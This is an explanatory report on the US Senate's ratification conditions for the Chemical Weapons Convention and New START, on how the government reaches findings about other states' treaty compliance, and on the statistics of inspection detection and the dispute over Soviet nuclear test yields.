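Many of the other certifications concern the convention's possible effects on the United States. Condition 5 forbids the government to give the OPCW any intelligence until the president certifies that procedures are in place to protect sources and methods. The agencies must remove anything that could reveal a source, jointly approve each release and judge that a leak would do no more than minimal damage. The Director of Central Intelligence can waive these rules only for one document or occasion at a time, and must certify that sharing the information is in the country's vital security interests. The president must report twice a year on what the United States has shared, and must report any leak within 15 days of learning of it.

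These safeguards may slow the inspections that condition 13 directs the president to seek. Before giving inspectors American information to guide them to a suspect building, the president would have to make the condition 5 certification or obtain a waiver. Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who led the case for the treaty, argued in a speech on govinfo that such information could help the OPCW carry out effective inspections, as it had helped nuclear inspectors in North Korea.

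Condition 7 concerns the Australia Group, an informal forum of countries that coordinate export controls on chemicals, pathogens and related equipment. Opponents feared that Article XI of the convention, which encourages trade in chemicals between parties, would give the group's members an excuse to relax those controls. Before ratification, the president had to certify that every member had promised at a high diplomatic level to maintain the controls. Every year since, presidents have had to certify that the controls are at least as effective as they were when the United States ratified the convention, and that the group is still "a viable mechanism" for limiting the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

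Under condition 7, a president who cannot make the annual certification must consult the Senate to obtain a resolution of support for staying in the convention. Condition 13 requires the same consultation, but only if the president makes a finding, and a president who makes none has no further duties under it. A president who does nothing under condition 7 misses the certification deadline, which senators can see.

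On the day of the final vote, Clinton went further in a letter to Lott. He wrote that if other parties used Article XI to justify trade that made the annual certification impossible, he would treat this as an extraordinary event that permits withdrawal, and would be prepared to leave the convention after consulting Congress. Lott called the assurances "specific and probably unprecedented" and announced that he would vote for the treaty. Senator Conrad Burns of Montana, who opposed it, thought the letter's wording could support either side. The letter, unlike condition 7, was not part of the resolution.

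The certification in condition 9 is easier to make. Each year the president must certify that limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming legitimate American firms. Schedule 1 lists chemical warfare agents and their precursors, most of which have little to do with legitimate commerce, according to the Arms Control Association.

Conditions 18 and 28 deal with inspections on American soil. The president had to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, and that if the owner of a site refused consent, the government would obtain a warrant before inspectors entered. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge, while a challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The criminal warrant could be difficult to get if the accusing government would not reveal its evidence.

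### Withholding half the contribution

Condition 16, which protects trade secrets, carries the resolution's most automatic penalty. The president must notify Congress within 30 days of receiving persuasive information that an OPCW employee has wilfully disclosed an American firm's confidential information and caused the firm a financial loss. The president then has 270 days to certify that the OPCW's director-general has waived the employee's legal immunity. Without that certification, the United States withholds half its annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget until the president certifies either that the immunity has been waived or that the matter has been resolved to the firm's satisfaction.

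Condition 3 gave the president 240 days after ratification, until late December 1997, to certify that the OPCW had an independent office to audit its work and investigate complaints. Without that certification, the United States would pay its full contribution to the OPCW for the first year, to 29 April 1998, and then withhold half until the president could certify.

Condition 22 capped the annual American assessment at $25 million, adjusted for inflation every three years, so half the assessment was at most $12.5 million at first. The larger risk was to American influence, because a member of the OPCW loses its vote once its arrears exceed what it owed for the previous two years. The United States would reach that point after about four years of withholding half its dues, or about two years if both penalties applied at once.

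A member in arrears can lose its vote under the convention, unless the cause is beyond its control. In condition 20, the Senate stated its view that Congress refusing to pay is beyond the executive's control. The Arms Control Association doubted that this would protect the US vote, because the OPCW decides whether the exception applies and might not accept that one branch of a government is outside that government's control.

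The resolution imposes no comparable penalty when the president cannot certify that a country is complying with the ban on chemical weapons. That is probably sensible, since withholding money from the OPCW would punish the inspectors for another country's violation. But it means that leaking a trade secret can have a more certain consequence under the resolution than hiding a chemical weapons factory.

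### What Clinton could certify in a day

Clinton made certifications under eight conditions on 25 April 1997, the day after the vote. The table shows when the certifications discussed above are due.

| Condition | What the president certifies | When |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The OPCW has an independent oversight office | Within 240 days of ratification |
| 5 | Procedures protect American intelligence | Before sharing any with the OPCW |
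| 7 | Australia Group members are keeping their export controls | Before ratification, then every year |
| 9 | The convention's limits do not significantly harm American firms | Before ratification, then every 1 January |
| 10 | Which closely watched countries are complying | Every 1 January |
| 16 | The OPCW has waived a leaker's immunity | Within 270 days of notifying Congress of the leak |
| 18 | Samples will stay in the United States | Once, before ratification |
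| 28 | Inspectors will need a warrant if an owner refuses consent | Once, before ratification |

Clinton's other four certifications covered the Senate's right to attach reservations (1), limits on aid to other parties (15), the use of tear gas (26) and the destruction of American chemical weapons (27). Nearly all eight certifications were promises about American conduct or statements of how the United States read the treaty, which a president can make without waiting for anyone else. The exception was the Australia Group certification, for which the White House had obtained confirmations from all 30 member countries by the morning of the vote. The certification about harm to industry could hardly have been false, because the convention took effect only four days later.

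The eight certifications did not cover whether another country was complying, or whether the United States could tell. Those judgements came later, in the recurring reports.

Clinton also narrowed one certification as he made it. Condition 26 required him to certify that the convention did not restrict American use of tear gas in certain peacetime and peacekeeping operations, even against combatants. The convention bans tear gas "as a method of warfare", and the Arms Control Association thought other parties might question whether the condition was consistent with that ban. Clinton made the certification in the Senate's words, then added that these operations were too limited to trigger the laws of war for American forces. In a separate message to the Senate, he promised to carry out all 28 conditions, but without prejudice to his constitutional powers.

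### The five conditions that the Senate removed

Jesse Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had introduced a draft with 33 conditions on 17 April. According to the Congressional Record (1997), the Senate approved the first 28 together on 23 April. The administration had agreed to those but not to the last five, which appear in the Congressional Record's *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997):

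- Condition 29 required the president to certify that Russia had ratified the convention and was obeying it, was making reasonable progress under a 1990 agreement to destroy chemical weapons, and was committed to giving them up.
- Condition 30 required certification that Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, North Korea, China and every state sponsor of terrorism had joined.
- Condition 31 required the president to reject all inspectors from countries that supported terrorism or had recently violated American nonproliferation law.
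- Condition 32 required certification that the parties had deleted Article X, on assistance against chemical attack, and parts of Article XI.
- Condition 33 required certification that compliance was "effectively verifiable".

Helms had a procedural advantage that Steve Symms lacked in 1988, because Helms's certifications were already in the draft. The agreement governing the debate allowed senators to move to strike the five conditions but not to soften them, so the treaty's supporters needed a majority to remove each one.

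In a speech published on govinfo, Lugar called four of the five conditions (29, 30, 32 and 33) "killers". All four required certifications before ratification, and he argued that no president could make them by 29 April, if ever. Condition 32 was the clearest case, because any single party could veto the amendments it required. Conditions 29 and 30 would have let Russian hardliners and hostile governments decide whether the United States joined.

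Supporters of condition 29 had a reasonable complaint about Russia, which had the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons. Lott said Russia had not carried out the 1990 agreement or submitted accurate data. Lugar replied that neither country had ratified that agreement, and that it would have let each keep 5,000 tons. He thought American ratification was the best way to get Russia to ratify the convention too.

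In the debate on condition 30, Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma argued that the threat came from hostile states, not from likely members such as Iceland and Costa Rica. But he said he would not trust the hostile states even if they joined. Joseph Biden, who managed the debate for the treaty's supporters, pointed out that his opponents wanted the hostile states to join but also argued that their membership would make the convention worthless. The Senate struck the condition by 71-29.

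Condition 31 was different because a president could have complied with it. Lugar objected that other governments would respond by rejecting American inspectors, and that the convention already let the United States refuse individual inspectors. He preferred to require the president to tell the intelligence committees the nationality of every approved inspector and any damaging information American agencies had about them. The treaty's critics would not consider a substitute. Lott did not think this condition would kill the treaty and hoped the Senate would keep it. The Senate removed it along with the other four.

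### Could any president have met condition 33?

Of the 33 conditions, only Condition 33 required the president to certify, before ratification, that the United States could detect cheating. It defined "effectively verifiable" to mean that the Director of Central Intelligence had certified to the president "a high degree of confidence" in the agencies' ability to detect militarily significant violations in a timely fashion and patterns of marginal violation over time. A militarily significant violation involved one metric ton or more of chemical agent, and "timely" meant within one year.

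Lott described the two-part test in condition 33 as the verification standard of the Reagan and Bush administrations. It resembles what James Baker had told senators about START I, but unlike Paul Nitze's definition, it set a quantity and a deadline. It also moved the central judgement from the president to the head of intelligence.

Condition 33 of Helms's draft demanded a certificate of high confidence in monitoring compliance, although condition 10 referred to the intelligence community's "low level of confidence in its ability to monitor compliance". Lugar said in the debate, published on govinfo, that the United States would "never be able to certify this level of monitoring confidence". He was almost certainly right about April 1997, because the director would have had to declare high confidence within days, when the agencies' published judgement was that their capability would be severely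 limited until about 2000. Defense Secretary William Perry, quoted in the Congressional Record (1996), had also said that detecting illicit production of small quantities would be "extremely difficult".

"Never" is harder to prove, since the agencies' forecast ended with the decade. Some of the difficulty came from the one-ton threshold. According to Lugar, General John Shalikashvili, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that Iran and Iraq used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their war. Defense Department studies had found that an enemy would need several hundred to a thousand tons to seriously disrupt American military logistics. Shalikashvili said a single ton could matter politically, especially if terrorists used it against unprotected people. Like the Chiefs in 1992, he would not name a militarily significant amount, because it depended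 on weather, terrain, the weapons and the target's defences.

Raising the threshold, even to several hundred tons, would not have been enough to save condition 33. Lugar claimed high confidence that the United States could detect an adversary turning illegal production into a real battlefield capability, which would also require munitions, handling facilities and trained troops. Nitze had made the same argument about hidden INF missiles. If Lugar was right, a president might have been able to certify that the United States could detect violations above the higher threshold. But the president still could not have certified the second half of the test, that it could detect a pattern of marginal violations. A small, secret programme would produce just such a pattern, and the agencies had said that a determined country could hide such a programme. The supporters' claim therefore holds up well.

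Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota had supported START II, a later nuclear treaty with Russia, because he thought it met the traditional standard. He argued that the chemical convention's value was in serious doubt if the United States could not detect cheating. Lugar answered that the agencies would have to track chemical weapons anyway, and that the convention's declarations and inspections would help them. Without the convention, a country that secretly made nerve gas would not be breaking any rule.

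Lugar had the better argument, mainly because the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons and would continue whether or not it joined. Under a nuclear treaty, an undetected cheater could gain an advantage over a country that had disarmed because of the treaty. Under this convention, the United States would give up very little beyond what it had already decided to give up. Condition 10 also kept the useful part of condition 33. It still requires the head of intelligence to tell Congress every year how confident the agencies are, but does not make American membership depend on the answer.

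## What did New START's conditions require?

In 1997 the Senate struck out a condition that would have required the president to certify, before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, that the United States could detect cheating. In December 2010 it required a similar certification for New START, to be repeated every year. This requirement was more reasonable because missile submarines are harder to disguise than nerve agent plants, which can pass for pesticide factories, and because New START gave American inspectors regular access to Russian bases.

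Four of the 14 conditions deal with compliance. Condition 2 concerns whether the United States can monitor the treaty, and condition 10 concerns whether Russia is obeying it. Conditions 1 and 4 set out what the president must do after concluding that Russia has committed a serious violation or intends to break out of the treaty's limits. Most of the others, including those on missile defence and weapons modernisation, do not concern Russian compliance.

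### Condition 2: can the United States see?

Condition 2 requires the president to certify that the United States can monitor Russian compliance and would have "timely warning of any Russian preparation to break out" of the treaty's central limits. Those limits were 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Providing that warning is harder than monitoring compliance because preparations begin before Russia has exceeded any limit.

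Each certification after the first had to come with a report on how the United States would use its collection systems and analysts to monitor the treaty, including a long-term plan that the president updated every year. The president could classify these reports.

The Congressional Record text provides no alternative for a president who cannot make the certification. It adds only the Senate's view that being unable to monitor Russian compliance would itself threaten American national security.

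### How one certification became an annual duty

Senator John Kerry, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, circulated a discussion draft of the resolution on 3 September 2010. According to a letter quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *New START and Senate Politics* (2010), the draft was based on the resolutions for START I and, in particular, START II, a 1993 treaty that the Senate approved but never took effect. The draft called for a single certification, about monitoring, within 90 days of New START's entry into force.

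Spring (2010), in the Heritage Foundation report *Advice and Consent?*, called Kerry's draft flawed and a revised version by Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, "slightly modified but still weak". On 14 September the two leaders of the Armed Services Committee requested regular reports. Carl Levin, its Democratic chairman, supported the treaty but asked for a report in each of the treaty's first five years on whether the verification provisions were adequate. John McCain, the senior Republican, asked for an annual report on "the level of national confidence in Russian compliance".

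Two days later the Foreign Relations Committee adopted Lugar's substitute and approved the resolution 14-4. The committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*, already contains the final wording of conditions 1, 2, 4 and 10. The full Senate added four more conditions in December, none about Russian compliance. The binding compliance requirements were therefore drafted in about two weeks.

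The annual requirement was a large improvement on the draft, because a monitoring judgement made in 2011 would have been of little use by 2020, after satellites had aged and Russia had deployed new missiles. Making the first certification due earlier also mattered, since the president had to make it while the United States could still stay out of the treaty.

But an early certification is also less well informed. The two countries had 45 days after entry into force to set up the database of their weapons, so a president certifying within 90 days could have looked at Russia's first declarations. A president certifying before entry into force could only predict how well the system would work, though later certifications could be based on experience.

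The Foreign Relations Committee, in its report of 1 October 2010, presented conditions 2 and 10 as its answer to both letters. Levin got more than he had asked for, because the requirement lasted as long as the treaty. McCain wanted a level of confidence, which can fall from high to moderate, but he got a certification, which has no levels. For the chemical convention, the Senate had required the kind of detail McCain wanted. He voted against New START.

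### Was the treaty verifiable enough to certify?

New START's inspectors had fewer rights than their predecessors under START I. Americans had monitored the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory for over 20 years, but they no longer did so under the new treaty. START I had also required Russia to share nearly all its telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test flight, and New START dropped that requirement. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, fewer than before, although some inspections combined work that had previously taken two visits.

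The treaty provided some new information in exchange. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, and Russia had to report most changes in its forces within five days. Woolf (2011), in *The New START Treaty*, explains that Russia would be in violation if the United States spotted even one missile that was not on a launcher anywhere other than its location in the database. American analysts could therefore detect a violation without finding a whole hidden force.

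Up to ten of the yearly inspections were at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the Russians had to tell the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. Under START I, inspectors could check only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type.

Inspecting ten missiles a year is a fairly good test for large-scale cheating, even though the sample is small. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would miss all the violations about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Thirty inspections, or three years' worth, would miss them only about 4% of the time. If Russia had cheated on one missile in 50, 30 inspections would still miss it more than half the time. The committee also said that confidence grows with the number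 of inspections and the size of the violation.

It also noted two complications. The first is that some missiles are at sea or on patrol when inspectors arrive, although Russia could not keep the same ones away indefinitely without the United States noticing. The second is that an extra warhead might not prove deliberate cheating. If Russia openly kept three warheads on some missiles of a type and four on others, a missile declared with three but carrying four could be a clerical error, and only a series of such errors would suggest a policy.

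The committee concluded that the treaty was effectively verifiable, provided that the United States gave high priority to monitoring it. It relied on the inspections and also argued that Russia had limited reason to cheat. Russia was shrinking its forces to save money and was already below the limit on missiles and bombers. New START also did not limit warheads in storage, so Russia could prepare for a larger force legally and had less reason to risk doing so in secret.

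Defense Secretary Robert Gates added that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout", partly because American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had. This is a good reason to worry less about cheating, but it weakens the standard that Paul Nitze had set out for the INF Treaty. Under that standard, verification is effective if it detects militarily significant violations in time. If no likely violation would be militarily significant, even poor monitoring meets the standard. Condition 2 partly avoids this problem because it also requires warning of Russian preparations, which a president cannot give unless the agencies have seen them.

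Five Republicans on the committee who opposed the treaty, James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe, wrote in their minority views that assuming Russian compliance "violates the historical record". They called the limits on warheads, missiles and inspections porous. They also noted that each bomber counted as one warhead whatever it carried, and predicted that Russia could easily have well over 2,000 real warheads deployed by the end of the treaty's ten years. The treaty would have allowed this, so their objection here was to its limits rather than to verification, and neither certification would have covered it.

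In the Congressional Record, Senator Mike Enzi of Wyoming objected to New START's verification regime, citing former Secretary of State James Baker's description of it as weaker than its predecessor. Enzi said the Senate "must require full verification". No arms control treaty has ever offered full verification, as George Shultz had told senators in 1988. McCain objected more carefully. He accepted that the United States might not need START I's inspections and telemetry to verify New START's simpler terms, but thought that without them it would gradually know less about Russian forces in general.

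Supporters replied that having no treaty would be worse. START I had expired in December 2009, and the Arms Control Association's *300 Days, No START Inspections. How Many More?* (2010) counted 1 October as the 300th day without inspections in Russia. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the committee that without the treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing". He overstated the point, since the satellites would have kept working, but it was a strong argument for ratification. It did not show that the treaty met the standard, because verification can be better than nothing and still miss serious cheating.

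The committee's judgement seems sound on the evidence of 2010, but it depended on good relations with Russia. Woolf observes that the negotiators cared far more about maintaining cooperation and openness than about blocking every way to cheat. The best argument for having made the certification annual is that the judgement would need to be reviewed if Russia stopped cooperating.

### Condition 10: is Russia obeying?

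Condition 10 required a report to the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees by 31 January each year, starting in 2012. The report had to include:

- each country's reductions during the previous year;
- a certification that Russia was in compliance, or "a detailed discussion of any noncompliance";
- a certification that the methods used to convert or eliminate weapons had left no ambiguity serious enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, or a list of the doubtful Russian cases and what the United States had done about them;
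- an assessment of how well the treaty's transparency measures were working, including exchanges of telemetry;
- an assessment of whether a strategic imbalance endangered the United States.

The item on conversion and elimination dealt with a known weakness. START I's rules for destroying weapons were so expensive that the United States left retired bombers rusting in Arizona and kept counting them under the treaty. New START let each country devise its own method, which it had to demonstrate if asked. It could then use that method even if the other country was still dissatisfied. The committee thought this reasonable but wanted to watch how it worked.

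Since a president has to answer conditions 2 and 10 separately, there are four combinations.

| American monitoring | Russian conduct | What the president could honestly send |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Complying | Both certifications |
| Sufficient | Violating | The monitoring certification and an account of the violation |
| Insufficient | Complying | No monitoring certification, and at best a weak assurance about compliance |
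| Insufficient | Violating | No monitoring certification, and an account of any violation the United States knows about |

The reports are easy to interpret when monitoring is sufficient. For example, the United States could see the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, a violation that the Soviet Union eventually admitted and remedied. A president reporting on such a case could certify that the monitoring was sufficient.

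Condition 10 allows the president to certify compliance or discuss noncompliance, but not to report that compliance can't be determined. If Russia is complying but monitoring is insufficient, a president with no evidence of cheating and no good way of finding any would have to overstate what is known to give either answer. Condition 10 of the resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same gap.

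If monitoring is insufficient and Russia is hiding its cheating, the president might wrongly make both certifications in good faith. The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe, for example, stayed hidden until 1990. If Russia instead turned inspectors away, it would be openly violating the treaty and also reducing what the United States could learn about its warheads. The president could describe the refusal in detail and still be unable to tell the Senate whether Russia was within the limits.

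### Conditions 1 and 4: what follows a finding

Condition 1 applies when a party's conduct violates the treaty or goes against its object and purpose, and threatens American security. The president must then consult the Senate, seek a high-level meeting, report on whether to stay in the treaty, and explain how the United States will make up for any harm.

This list is shorter than the one for the chemical convention, with no sanctions and no return to the Senate after a year, but it requires the president to state in writing whether the treaty is still worth keeping. The committee did not expect the clause to be needed but wanted to settle the steps in advance.

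In a letter to the committee, Gates had promised that if there were "any signs" of Russian cheating, the executive would immediately raise the matter through diplomatic channels, take it to higher levels if necessary and keep the Senate informed. His promise covered minor violations, which condition 1 does not, but like Clinton's 1997 letter to Trent Lott, it was not part of the resolution.

Condition 4 covers conduct that condition 1 might miss. New START did not limit reserve warheads, so Russia could build them up for a breakout without violating the treaty. If the president determines, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence, that Russia intends to exceed the central limits, the president must immediately inform the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees, with a view to deciding whether Russia's plans jeopardise the "supreme interests" of the United States, the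 treaty's test for withdrawal. The committee had noted that a breakout could matter more as both arsenals shrank, because each extra warhead would be a larger share of the total.

The committee's report describes this duty in two ways. In one passage, the president must inform the two committees, as the resolution requires. In another, the president must "consult with the Senate" about whether to remain in the treaty. Only the weaker requirement, to inform the committees, is binding, and it does not specify who decides whether withdrawal is justified.

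### Strict compliance as a declaration

The Senate put two other compliance provisions in declaration 6, outside the binding conditions. It declared that New START would remain in American interests only to the extent that Russia was "in strict compliance", and that it expected at least four briefings a year, including some before and after meetings of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed disputes. The chemical convention's resolution has close equivalents of both provisions in a binding condition.

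The placement matters most for the statement about strict compliance, which is a declaration. A president can therefore report a violation and still recommend staying in the treaty. If the Senate had made strict compliance a binding test, a president reporting under condition 1 could never have found that the treaty still served American interests. The declaration let the Senate state a strong principle without forcing a president to leave the treaty over a late notification or a badly dismantled launcher. Such breaches were likely, since the START I commission had dealt with disputes over procedures throughout that treaty's 15 years.

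Putting the briefings in a declaration rather than a condition probably made little difference at first. The executive assured the committee that it would provide them, as it had under similar declarations for earlier treaties. If an administration had stopped the briefings, it would have broken that assurance without violating a condition.

Condition 8 required the president to consult the Foreign Relations Committee's two leaders at least 15 days before the commission met to consider certain additions to the treaty, so that they could discuss whether the change needed the Senate's consent. The Senate did not require advance notice of disputes about cheating, so senators had to rely on goodwill for it.

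### The first ten years

President Obama made the first monitoring certification on 2 February 2011, three days before the treaty entered into force. Over the following decade, the United States certified in the State Department's annual reports that Russia was in compliance.

The two countries carried out 328 inspections, by the State Department's count, before suspending them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Each could make up to 18 a year, or 324 between them in the first nine years, so both must have used almost their full quotas. They had also exchanged more than 20,000 notifications by early 2021, when they extended the treaty for five years.

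The suspension exposed a weakness in condition 2, under which the president certifies that monitoring, together with the verification activities "provided for" in the treaty, is sufficient. The treaty still provided for inspections after March 2020, but nobody was carrying them out. On a literal reading, a president could have counted them anyway. A stricter reading, closer to the Senate's purpose, would have required the president to judge whether satellites, data exchanges and notifications were enough on their own. The question became more pressing in 2023, when the executive could not certify Russian compliance, and it was still open when the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed the expiration two days later.

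## How does the US government decide whether another state is complying?

New START's resolution required the president to judge Russia's compliance every year, but officials well below the president did most of the judging. Intelligence agencies collected evidence, State Department officials compared it with the treaty's wording, and departments argued over the result. The United States assesses compliance with other arms control agreements in much the same way.

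### From evidence to a finding

DeSutter (2005) set out the usual steps in *Are Our Old Concepts of Verification Obsolete?* while she was assistant secretary of state in charge of verification. The first hint of a violation may come from a satellite, an inspection report, a country's own declarations, a diplomat or a dissident group. Officials then read the agreement to establish exactly what the country promised. Meanwhile they look for more evidence, giving most weight to information that several independent sources confirm. If American diplomats have already raised the matter, officials check whether the other government's answers settle any doubts. Finally they weigh the evidence against the obligation and propose a finding to the president, whom DeSutter called the "ultimate arbiter".

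Whether a state is complying can depend on how officials interpret the agreement's wording. By 1990 nobody disputed that three Eastern European countries held SS-23 missiles, but whether the Soviet Union had broken the INF Treaty depended partly on what the treaty meant by "its". Officials may also have to judge a government's purpose. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promise not to make nuclear weapons and must declare their nuclear material to international inspectors. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019) explains that failing to declare a small amount of material could be a technical error in one country but noncompliance in another whose government was hiding the material or doing related weapons work.

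Intelligence analysts often express high, moderate or low confidence in their conclusions. The National Intelligence University distinguishes confidence from probability. Analysts may think an event is probable but have only moderate confidence in that estimate. They rarely used explicit confidence levels before the controversy over a 2002 study of Iraq's weapons.

In arms control, the agencies must also judge how likely they would be to notice a given kind of cheating because, as DeSutter said of inspections, a lack of evidence does not necessarily show that there was no cheating.

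### Who drafts, who can object and who signs

The State Department's arms control bureau leads the drafting of the annual compliance report. Other officials have varying power over the text.

| Official | Part in the annual report |
|---|---|
| Secretary of State | Prepares the report and sends it to Congress for the president |
| Director of National Intelligence | Must agree to the report |
| Secretaries of Defense and Energy, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Can object, but State only has to consult them |
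| President | Has the final say on what the United States finds |

Agencies do much of their arguing before a draft reaches these officials. In an earlier edition of the report, the U.S. Department of State (2005) described extensive debate over the findings and said that an interagency body, the Verification and Compliance Analysis Working Group, managed the analysis of other countries' conduct.

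Title 22 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Defense another way to object. The secretary must notify the president of foreign activity that may be inconsistent with a treaty and significantly threatens American security, if the latest annual report omitted the case or described it very differently. This helps officials who think the report is too lenient, but not those who think it accuses a country unfairly. The latter group's best protection is that State needs the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence. Title 22 also requires State to summarise the intelligence agencies' own conclusions in detail, at least in classified annexes, so members of Congress can compare them with the published finding.

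Presidents sign some certifications themselves, as Obama did for New START in the White House's *Message to the Senate on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2011).

### "Violation", "concern" and "cannot certify"

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) defines a "violation" as an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means that officials have reason to suspect a breach but have not made a determination, because the facts or the law remain uncertain. For political promises that are not legally binding, the report uses "adherence" instead of "compliance."

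Some findings do not even raise a concern about current compliance. In 2025 the State Department wrote that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the NPT in 2024, but that Burma's silence about its past nuclear work remained worrying.

Earlier administrations used graded terms such as "probable violation" and "likely violation", and the wording has kept changing. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020) gives the example of US findings on Russia under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2003 and 2005 the United States found Russia in violation because its declarations were incomplete. By 2010 it said only that it was "unable to ascertain" whether they were complete. In 2020 it found Russia in violation for using a nerve agent in Britain, and added that it "cannot certify" that Russia had declared everything it should.

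Condition 10 of the Senate's resolution on that convention has no category for countries about which the agencies know too little, and the phrase "cannot certify" fills that gap. It lets a president withhold a certification without accusing the country of a violation. But readers cannot tell whether the agencies have evidence of a hidden stockpile or only lack proof that none exists.

Ford, an assistant secretary of state who was also performing the duties of the under secretary for arms control, treats the findings since 1984 as a record of how Moscow's behaviour worsened, improved and worsened again. The findings on chemical weapons fit that account less well, because their wording softened between 2005 and 2010 even though, according to Ford, the United States still could not certify that Russia was complying.

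### Why small violations can escape

An invented example shows how a country could break a treaty undetected even though the treaty meets the standard of effective verification. Suppose that a treaty covers 40 declared sites and that inspectors visit 10 of them each year, chosen at random. If *N* is the number of sites, *n* the number of visits and *k* the number of sites with violations, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

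P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to a clean site.

A simpler calculation gives the same answer for two violating sites. Inspectors leave 30 of the 40 sites unvisited, so they miss the first violating site with probability 30/40. If they miss it, 29 of the other 39 sites are unvisited, so they miss the second with probability 29/39. Multiplying the two gives a 56% chance of missing both and a 44% chance of catching at least one. With five violating sites, the chance of missing them all is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 × 26/36, or 22%, and the chance of catching at least one is 78%.

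The odds improve if the violations stay in place and the inspectors draw a new sample each year.

| Sites with violations | Caught within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| 2 | 44% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 78% | 95% | 99% |

Suppose also that cheating at one or two sites would bring no military advantage, and that cheating at five would take three years to bring any. By Paul Nitze's definition, the treaty is effectively verifiable, because inspectors would almost certainly detect the larger violation in time. But a violation at a single site would more likely than not go unnoticed for two years. That makes it harder for the treaty to pass James Baker's additional test, that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations.

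The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one and that all violations are at declared sites. If the country cheats at a secret forty-first site, the inspectors have no chance of finding it. DeSutter thought inspections contributed very little in such cases.

### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

American officials faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not approve the treaty until September 1990, but both governments said they were keeping to it in the meantime. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect a test of that size, but *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993) explains that measuring its yield was difficult.

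Seismologists measured the magnitude of the shock waves and converted it into a yield using a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

They derived A and B from past explosions, including American tests in Nevada. The bias correction accounted for differences in geology, which Evernden and Marsh (1987) described in *Physics Today*. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet test looked larger than a Nevada test of the same yield. American scientists had known since the mid-1960s that they needed a correction. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

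In 1976, when the two countries began observing the 150-kiloton limit, the US Air Force's monitoring centre started to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Applying half the correction still left a large error because the scale is logarithmic. If the Kazakh site had needed the same correction as the Alaskan one, applying half of it would have made a 150-kiloton test look like 290 kilotons (150 times the square root of 300/80).

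The treaty required the two countries to exchange data on their test sites once they ratified it, including the yields of two past tests in each distinct area. American scientists could have used those yields to set the correction. But senators hesitated to approve the treaty, partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. Without ratification, the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

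In 1987 an interagency committee considered whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that the committee split three to three. State, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not think a violation was probable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which drafted the compliance reports at the time, thought it was. Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. Hafemeister believes the process was political and was meant to relieve pressure on the United States to accept Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

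In the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a critic who suspected Soviet cheating claimed that after the United States cut its yield estimates, the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests within a year and again appeared to exceed the limit. But a country that had been testing well below 150 kilotons and then moved up to the limit would have produced the same pattern, because measurement error alone will push some readings over. Van der Vink and Paine report that even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests seemed too large, but all fell within the expected scatter.

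The administration's public case was weaker. American methods had an uncertainty factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a true 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was equally likely to be measured above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error to help it.

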